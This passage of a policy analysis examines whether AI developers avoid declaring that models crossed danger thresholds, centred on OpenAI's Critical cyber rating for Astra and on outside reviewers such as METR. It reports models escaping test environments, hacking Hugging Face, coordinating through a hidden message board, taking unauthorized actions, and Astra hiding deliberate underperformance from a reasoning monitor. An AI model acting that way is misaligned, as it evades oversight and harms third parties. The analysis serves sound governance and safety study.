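The first changes also added duties. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involves tools, for models at or above the level of a model called Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing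 needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also required stronger isolation for code that models write, and said a significant number of projects would stay paused until they met the new standard.

It is less clear who will apply the new rules. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

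On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

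OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before each new stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sealed environments without live internet access. Before staff use a model widely, the company tests whether it behaves as intended. This partly avoids the problem of a missed threshold, because some checks apply at every stage whether or not anyone has declared a crossing.

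As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version therefore still sets out what Critical requires, while the company describes much of its newer practice in blog posts. Until the replacement is published, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it will keep the duty to halt at Critical.

### Unworkable duties and duties about to apply

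The duty to protect models from state-backed thieves was probably unworkable for one company in the time available, as both Karnofsky and his critic argued. But company leaders also thought that within two years models might cross the thresholds that would trigger the duty. Anthropic had good reason to drop it, but would have been under growing pressure to do so even without a good reason.

A smaller change in 2025 came much closer to its deadline. On May 14, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop, where before it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic argued that a novice would be more likely to get weapons help by tricking a public model than from a stolen copy, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk.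 Karnofsky adds that stopping skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. The official explanation may be right, but it covers only the threat, not this difficulty.

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion in April 2025, reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), is harder to classify. Several of its models had scored Medium for persuasion, one level below the point at which the old framework barred release. OpenAI was therefore fairly close to triggering the duty, and it isn't clear that it could have met it, because a persuasive model persuades people through ordinary conversation, where a filter has little to block.

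The clearest case of a workable duty being removed just before it applied involves AI R&D-4, Anthropic's threshold for entry-level AI research. Anthropic could no longer cleanly rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. A crossing would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the risk was acceptable, and it had just shown it could do this by preparing such a document as a precaution. Later in February 2026, the rewrite abolished both the threshold and the requirement. The public may not have lost much information, since the Risk Reports cover much of the same ground and appear at least twice a year. But Anthropic can now conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptable and remain free to continue.

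## Why OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed its highest threshold

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI developers avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its policy. Nearly four weeks earlier, it had admitted that it could not rule this out, and it had paused some of its own work. But in the same post that announced the finding, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and it released the model two days later. How strongly the case counts against the claim depends on what the finding still required OpenAI to do by the time the company announced it.

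### From suspicion to release

The July breach of Hugging Face was already slowing OpenAI's research when the first worrying results on Astra arrived, though Astra had no part in the breach. OpenAI had paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it was letting projects resume one at a time. In the first week of August, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

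On the night of August 6, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. It published that conclusion the next day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Some of Astra's training |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical | Any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
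| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause | Its largest planned training run |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run under the new rules | Some smaller experimental runs |
| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Astra's most advanced cyber functions, except for a small group of testers |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | The same functions |

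OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the breach. Neither of the posts that mention the pause gives its dates, so it may have begun before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The pauses that applied specifically to Astra, and the longer hold on large runs, are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI gave up because of the threshold.

### The definition and the evidence

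Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find zero-days (security flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) and build working exploits to attack through them, at all levels of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened means well-defended) without human intervention. The second is that, given only a general goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

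OpenAI first ran standard tests, including ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript code. Astra scored 100% on it, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during it.

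The expert-led tests came closer to the definition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but could not offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a widely used browser's protections. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defenses, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

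The results from outside OpenAI were less clear. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, "Elite".

OpenAI could have used these results to avoid declaring that Astra had crossed the threshold. It could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, or cited Irregular's results and called the evidence inconclusive. Either argument would have sounded like honest doubt and been hard for outsiders to refute. OpenAI made the declaration anyway, which is the best evidence in this episode that it was not looking for a reason to avoid it.

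### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The delay to Astra's release is also hard to measure, because the company had not announced a release date. Astra came out 27 days after the first warning, so the warning cannot have delayed it by more than that.

The monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI extended it from its own use of Astra to customers' use whenever the model works with tools, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the compute cost as significant. Customers also face inconvenience. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, and that the limits would block some useful defensive work.

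Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, ordinary users could get help with tasks such as reviewing code for security problems but not with writing exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw can be attacked. It completed 92% with the settings for Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders.

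This restriction took little away from ordinary users, since Sol completed only 5% of the same requests without special access. Security professionals lost more, because they had to wait while OpenAI gradually opened Daybreak Blue to them. So did OpenAI, which could not yet sell them Astra's most distinctive ability.

The finding delayed OpenAI's research by some weeks, took up a lot of computing power and lost the company some sales. That is a real burden, but much smaller than the pause Anthropic's leaders feared, which might have lasted years. The Astra case can't show what OpenAI would do if a finding required a pause that long.

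### Did the policy work as written?

OpenAI's behavior in early August supports this explanation well. It published its suspicion within a day of forming it and imposed new controls while the question was still open, though its policy let it wait for a finding before applying the full Critical requirements. In effect, it used a rule-out standard at the level where a developer has the most reason to demand proof that the threshold has been crossed.

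The policy requires a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and whether OpenAI complied is harder to judge. On August 7, it paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules and let the rest continue. That may satisfy the policy, since OpenAI was specifying the safeguards at the same time, but a partial pause is milder than the word "halt" suggests. OpenAI alone also decided which work met the rules.

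The policy was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had paused some training because of the Hugging Face breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI might also have tightened security around a model as capable as Astra even without a threshold. The policy provided a published definition to test Astra against and a promise that critics could quote if the company ignored the result.

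### A finding that arrived with its safeguards

The order of events fits a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI made the finding when it would require little further action. By then, OpenAI had already restarted the large training run and met most of the requirements the finding would trigger. Colin Powell's declaration of genocide in Darfur was similar in that he said it dictated no new action.

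But OpenAI had accepted much of the burden on August 7, before it knew how long the work would take or whether the safeguards would be good enough. The readiness of the safeguards may explain when it made the formal finding, but not that earlier decision.

Honest doubt could also explain the 25 days between the two announcements. The expert-led attacks took about 53 hours in total, so the model's running time accounts for little of the gap, but the specialists also had to prepare the tests and check the exploits, and Irregular needed time for its own work. The date of the successful attack on the official browser would help settle whether doubt explains the gap. If Astra succeeded in the middle of August, OpenAI had its best evidence about two weeks before it used the word "Critical", but if the attack came in the last days of the month, the company acted quickly.

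Announcing both conclusions together also shifted the commercial pressure to the judgment about safeguards, because the release now depended on OpenAI's leaders finding them sufficient. The evidence for that judgment was good in some respects. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and four outside teams found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company then worked to block them.

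Other results were worse. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behavior if Astra tried it. OpenAI published this result, but "sufficient" was a matter of judgment, and outsiders saw only a summary of the report behind that judgment.

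### What a developer can gain by declaring

Declaring a crossing can also benefit a developer, and the term B in the earlier model of the decision covers this benefit. The most obvious benefit is publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release without special protections makes it sound very capable, and OpenAI put Astra on sale two days after describing it that way. Banks and software companies may also pay for access to an ability that the general public can't have.

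A declaration can also help a company in its dealings with governments and competitors. The Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before release, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" it about the delay. A company that reports bad news early may get more say over the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used the announcement of the pause to call for ways to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries. OpenAI would lose less by slowing down if its competitors did the same.

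The publicity explanation is the weakest of the four. OpenAI could have advertised Astra's test scores without calling the model Critical. It also rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, although the model solved 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reported that this score was under its threshold. A company that mainly wanted to impress customers would have been tempted to claim that its model could speed up AI research, especially since Astra already had the company's strongest safeguards.

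The August announcements weren't obviously good advertising either. OpenAI was telling customers that a product was late and reminding them that it had recently lost control of other models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the pause as closer to a concession. Publicity may have made the September finding easier to accept, but it does little to explain the August pause.

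### How the breach raised the price of silence

By early August, OpenAI's ability to contain its models was in serious doubt. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that OpenAI's models had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. The models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Forlini reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called keeping track of such activity "101 of agent monitoring".

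Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had documented 19 unauthorized actions by models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI during cyber tests. American lawmakers called for new controls, including an AI Kill Switch Act, according to a news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

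OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent about Astra. If Astra had later escaped, or a journalist had learned about the test results, the company would have had to explain why it said nothing weeks after the worst incident in its history. Both the chance that its silence would be exposed and the damage from exposure had risen. OpenAI raised the chance further by inviting government agencies to test Astra.

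OpenAI's post of August 18 named the Hugging Face breach as one of two developments behind its new safeguards. That makes it hard to fully accept the company's statement to reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

But the breach can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High before any such incident, so it already tended to act when in doubt, at least when the required safeguards were manageable. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from tests. Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause.

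The most plausible account combines several of these causes. Under its policy, OpenAI had to assess whether Astra was Critical, and the breach made it much harder to give a reassuring answer or to delay giving one. By September the evidence was stronger and the finding required little more of the company, so it had few reasons left not to declare the threshold crossed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have issued the August warning if the breach had not happened.

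### The British test in December

Three months later, Britain's AI Security Institute provided an outside check on the finding. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, the hardest the institute had built. Staff had left a weak route for models to discover in earlier networks, but they left none in this one, so a model had to find its own way in.

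Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave the models no human help.

| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
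|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the results bear mainly on the second condition in OpenAI's definition, a new attack carried out from start to finish on a hardened target. The models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier tests.

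The test doesn't perfectly match the definition. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network also had automated defenses but no security team watching it. The test is therefore weaker evidence that Astra could break in from outside, and no evidence about whether it could avoid people looking for it. Still, 23 successes in 23 completed runs make it very unlikely that OpenAI had exaggerated Astra's ability for effect.

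The result for Sol is harder to interpret. Sol failed every attempt, which is consistent with OpenAI's earlier rating of High, one level below Critical. The failures are also some evidence that OpenAI had not been hiding a Critical model under a lower rating before the breach. But Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts. Failure on one network is also weak evidence about the other condition, finding and exploiting zero-days in many systems. Sol had some ability of that kind, since it solved 17% of the challenges that Irregular classed as hard.

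A test in late 2026 also cannot show how carefully OpenAI had assessed Sol earlier. A company can reach the right rating with weak tests or for self-serving reasons. Because Sol and Astra performed so differently, the comparison includes no borderline model, and an incentive to avoid declaring that a threshold has been crossed would have the most influence in borderline cases.

### Anthropic and Google

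Anthropic faced a similar question several months before OpenAI. In April, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself. It was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on such a network. The institute reported that a later version also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

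Anthropic had no cyber threshold to declare crossed, but it still restricted a powerful model. In June it released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

This does not meet the definition of strategic non-designation, because Anthropic had no finding to withhold. The abilities Mythos Preview showed in April also fell well short of OpenAI's definition of Critical. But without the missing threshold, the public cannot tell from Anthropic's policy whether the company thinks any of its later models are as dangerous as Astra. That matters because most of the 19 unauthorized actions the British institute documented involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

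Google's policy has a Critical Capability Level for help with cyberattacks, but Google does not appear to have announced a pause in 2026 comparable to OpenAI's.

The British institute plans to test other companies' models on the network that Astra defeated. If a model from Anthropic or Google does as well, that company and OpenAI will have similar evidence but different duties. Comparing what they declare would then be the best way to tell whether the duties make a difference.

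## Giving the decision, or a check on it, to outsiders

An outside judge does not have to pay for the safeguards that a finding would require, which is one reason the British institute's test of Astra was more convincing than OpenAI's own rating. But an outsider can have other reasons to give the answer the company wants, especially if the company chooses and pays the outsider. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how much this can matter.

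### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each factory picked an approved auditor, agreed on a price and paid it. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules and left the other 240 under the usual system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also did "back-checks", repeating the measurements at some plants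 soon after an audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% were. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful about the plants that weren't paying them, so the false reports came mostly from the usual system rather than from a few dishonest or incompetent firms.

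Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator had always been able to punish those plants, but now it had usable readings of their pollution.

Actual smokestack emissions are not especially likely to fall just below the limit, so the clustering of reported readings there was itself a sign of false reports. AI companies publish too few borderline scores for outsiders to run the same check. Ten near misses would be hard to explain by luck, but outsiders can learn little from a single one, like the one for Claude Opus 4.5.

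In the earlier model of the decision, hiring an outsider can make things worse. Suppose that an auditor bears none of the harm, loses a client worth 4 by reporting a crossing, and has a 0.2 chance of being exposed and losing 25 after wrongly clearing an AI model. The auditor will report a crossing only if its probability is above 4/(0.2 × 25), or 0.8, compared with 0.67 for the developer. If back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 0.8, the auditor will report at any probability above 0.2. An auditor who is randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee has no client to lose, so will report at any probability above zero. Such an auditor has no reason to hide a crossing but might raise false alarms, so back-checks have to catch false alarms as well as missed crossings.

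The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It would also be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had plenty of approved auditors, and an engineer can measure a smokestack's emissions again within days. Only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so testers would be chosen at random from a very short list.

### The Famine Review Committee

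Declaring a famine has some of the political force of declaring a genocide, but famine is defined numerically. The definition comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which UN agencies, aid organizations and other bodies run together. An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children suffer from acute malnutrition, and at least two in every 10,000 people die each day from hunger or hunger combined with disease.

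Analysts in each country do the routine classifications, and the government often chairs the group. A government may not want to admit that its people are starving, particularly if its own army is partly responsible. When the analysts suspect famine or can't agree, the Famine Review Committee examines the evidence. Its members are a few outside specialists in food, nutrition and mortality who do not represent any government or agency. They can find famine on "solid" evidence for all three conditions, or on "reasonable" evidence, which means clear evidence for two and good grounds to infer the third.

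The committee has rejected findings as well as made them. In spring 2024 FEWS NET, an early-warning service funded by the US government, concluded that famine was possible, if not likely, in northern Gaza. The committee reviewed the analysis that June and did not think the evidence supported it. In August 2025 the committee found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel rejected the finding and disputed the data, but the committee's earlier refusal makes it harder to argue that it is biased toward finding famine.

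Independence doesn't help the committee much when data are missing. Malnutrition and death rates come from surveys, and whoever controls the roads can keep the survey teams out. In August 2024 the committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher in Darfur. It suspected similar conditions in two nearby camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, but lacked the data to classify them.

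That December, Sudan's government suspended its cooperation with the IPC, accusing it of issuing unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. The committee still published its new findings a day later, including famine in both camps. Poor access had already helped delay the famine finding by four months. Under the lower standard of evidence, the committee can infer one missing number, but not all three.

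An outsider can also come under pressure from its funders. In December 2024 FEWS NET published another warning about northern Gaza. The American ambassador to Israel said it relied on outdated population figures, FEWS NET's funders in the US government asked for a retraction, and FEWS NET withdrew it. The objection was reasonable, since far fewer people may have remained in the area than the report assumed. But the US government was also Israel's main arms supplier and had its own reasons to dislike the finding.

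An AI developer is in a stronger position than Sudan's government because it controls nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model and may also choose the reviewer.

### Who chooses and briefs Anthropic's reviewers

Once Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the research threshold, it must commission an outside review of any Risk Report that is heavily redacted. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require a review. Because the requirement depends on Anthropic's own finding, the company can avoid the review by not making that finding.

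The trust can get around this problem. Its members may not directly own Anthropic stock, and they elect a majority of the company's board, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Since April 29, 2026, the trust has been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if the company has not declared a crossing. But the review can be private, and the trust learns about the models mostly from the company's briefings.

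Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust has to approve them. The reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can give misleading results. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also must not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone who works there.

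The rule on income is looser. A reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a reviewer could still get most of its income from them. The policy does not specify who pays for a review or how to set the fee. METR, which has done much of this work, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

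Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of when the board and the trust do, redacted only where the law requires. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They have to cover the report's reasoning, any disagreements with its main claims, and whether the public redactions are justified. They may criticize Anthropic's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The policy entitles them to the report and some answers to questions, but not to the underlying data or the models.

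The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board, so an outside review normally arrives after they have decided. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report, but has not promised this. A critical review can embarrass the company or persuade the board to step in, but it does not block anything.

Anthropic also plans to have outsiders check, roughly once a year, whether it has followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Many developers don't promise even internal checks of this kind. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

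### What METR found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of the process, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR's later criticism of the February 2026 report seems to have had some effect, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer that helps improve a report may end up judging an argument it helped write. METR partly addressed this by publishing its original and updated reviews, with a list of the differences.

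In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The report included a review by Claude, which might catch mistakes but is hardly an outside check on a report about Claude models. On October 20, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought that Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well.

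They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This conclusion is much less comforting than "low risk" sounds. An argument that depends on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models improve. If the methods might miss a higher risk, another reassuring result from them is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Outsiders could not have learned about the monitoring from the published report, so access to the private version made a difference in this case.

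Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes. The power to veto can still make reviewers cautious, though the criticism in this review suggests that it did not restrain them much.

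Anthropic had already announced different terms for future work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from October 15, which gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic's offices and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

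On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the Risk Report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge the basis for this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its overall view of the risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

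Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since details of how it uses AI to speed up its research would help competitors do the same. But it also means that evidence about the research threshold is the hardest for a company to publish. The review shows that outsiders with good access can reach a less reassuring view of a threshold than the public record alone would support. METR's doubt doesn't prove that Anthropic avoided a finding, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. The company had also revised the threshold a week before July 15.

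### Doubts about METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. The essay argues that the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic. It also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR.

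The last point, that Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, is the hardest to answer. METR's ties did not prevent two critical reviews that autumn, and its staff could grow. But even an unpaid reviewer who wants to keep that access has something to lose, much like an auditor in Gujarat who wanted to keep a client.

Anthropic's other evaluators may have different conflicts. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also sells services built on Claude. It says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one supplier, but it still has a commercial reason to want Claude to seem safe.

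A partial remedy is to let other people check the reviewers' work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own view. That would make it easier to see which reviewers are competent, and harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, says, for example, that careful readers of METR's investigative report on the Hugging Face breach could interpret the events about as well as its writers. Such a report is the nearest thing in AI to the back-checks in Gujarat, though it doesn't include a second measurement. The November redactions show how much such reports depend on the company's consent.

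Cotra also thinks that talk of auditing is premature. Most of AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of a model are too vague to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. On this view, reviewers should spend more time looking for new evidence than checking the company's argument, because a reviewer who only checks the argument will miss whatever the company left out.

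### Letting a government decide

Experts seem to trust companies as judges even less than they trust governments. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Leaving thresholds to companies for now and to governments later averaged −1.03, and leaving them to governments alone averaged −0.42.

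Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Private-sector respondents were less keen than others to tell an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.33.

The survey is a limited guide to who should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a different job from setting one. The experts disagreed more than usual about whether third-party auditors, accredited or not, should make that decision. Fewer than half of the people invited took part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

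In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three main proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. States could keep stricter laws.

The proposals differ in what would happen if officials put off a decision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market until the regulator decided. If the government can only block a release, the developer can release the model while officials hesitate. Officials could then avoid an unwelcome finding by not making one, as the State Department did over Rwanda. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so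 officials would have more to argue about before they blocked anything.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Their role would be similar to METR's at Anthropic, but required by law, so a company could not ask them to leave after a bad report. Developers would also be liable when a model does something to a third party that they did not intend, which would raise the cost of missing a crossing whether or not anyone had declared it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given that OpenAI's models went from failing the British institute's hardest test to passing it within a few months.

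A regulator would have its own reasons not to find a model dangerous. The Commerce Department, for example, also promotes American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A government may also want a powerful model for its armed forces, worry about falling behind China, or depend on growth from AI investment. It could also be too quick to find a model dangerous, for example if it wanted to punish a company that had opposed its policies. Britain leaves it to courts to decide whether a genocide has occurred, but a court would probably rule on a model long after its release.

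Giving outsiders legal powers doesn't remove the problem, as bank supervision shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. The supervisors had access, public salaries and legal powers, but the standard still rose when their superiors wanted lighter regulation.

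### What an outside check needs

| | Gujarat auditors under the new rules | Famine Review Committee | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Plants had to admit them | Depends on governments and armed groups | Similar to an employee's, by agreement with Anthropic |
| Pay | Fixed fee from a central fund | Members do not represent the country under review; donors fund the wider system | METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations |
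| Publication | Reports went to the regulator | The committee publishes its findings | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Opening an inquiry | Every plant, every year | Analysts suspect famine or disagree | Under the policy, Anthropic or its trust decides |

Access is the condition that has improved most in AI, but it is only useful to people who know what to look for. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, wanted evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well. Reviewers also need access that the developer can't end at any time, because the risk of losing it gives them a reason to please the developer. A fixed term would help even if the law did not require it.

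A reviewer's fee, future contracts and continued access should not depend on what the reviewer concludes. Every developer could pay into a central fund that covers the reviews, and someone other than the developers could assign the reviewers. Because so few organizations are qualified, the assignments could not be very random at first, but a company could no longer replace a reviewer it disliked.

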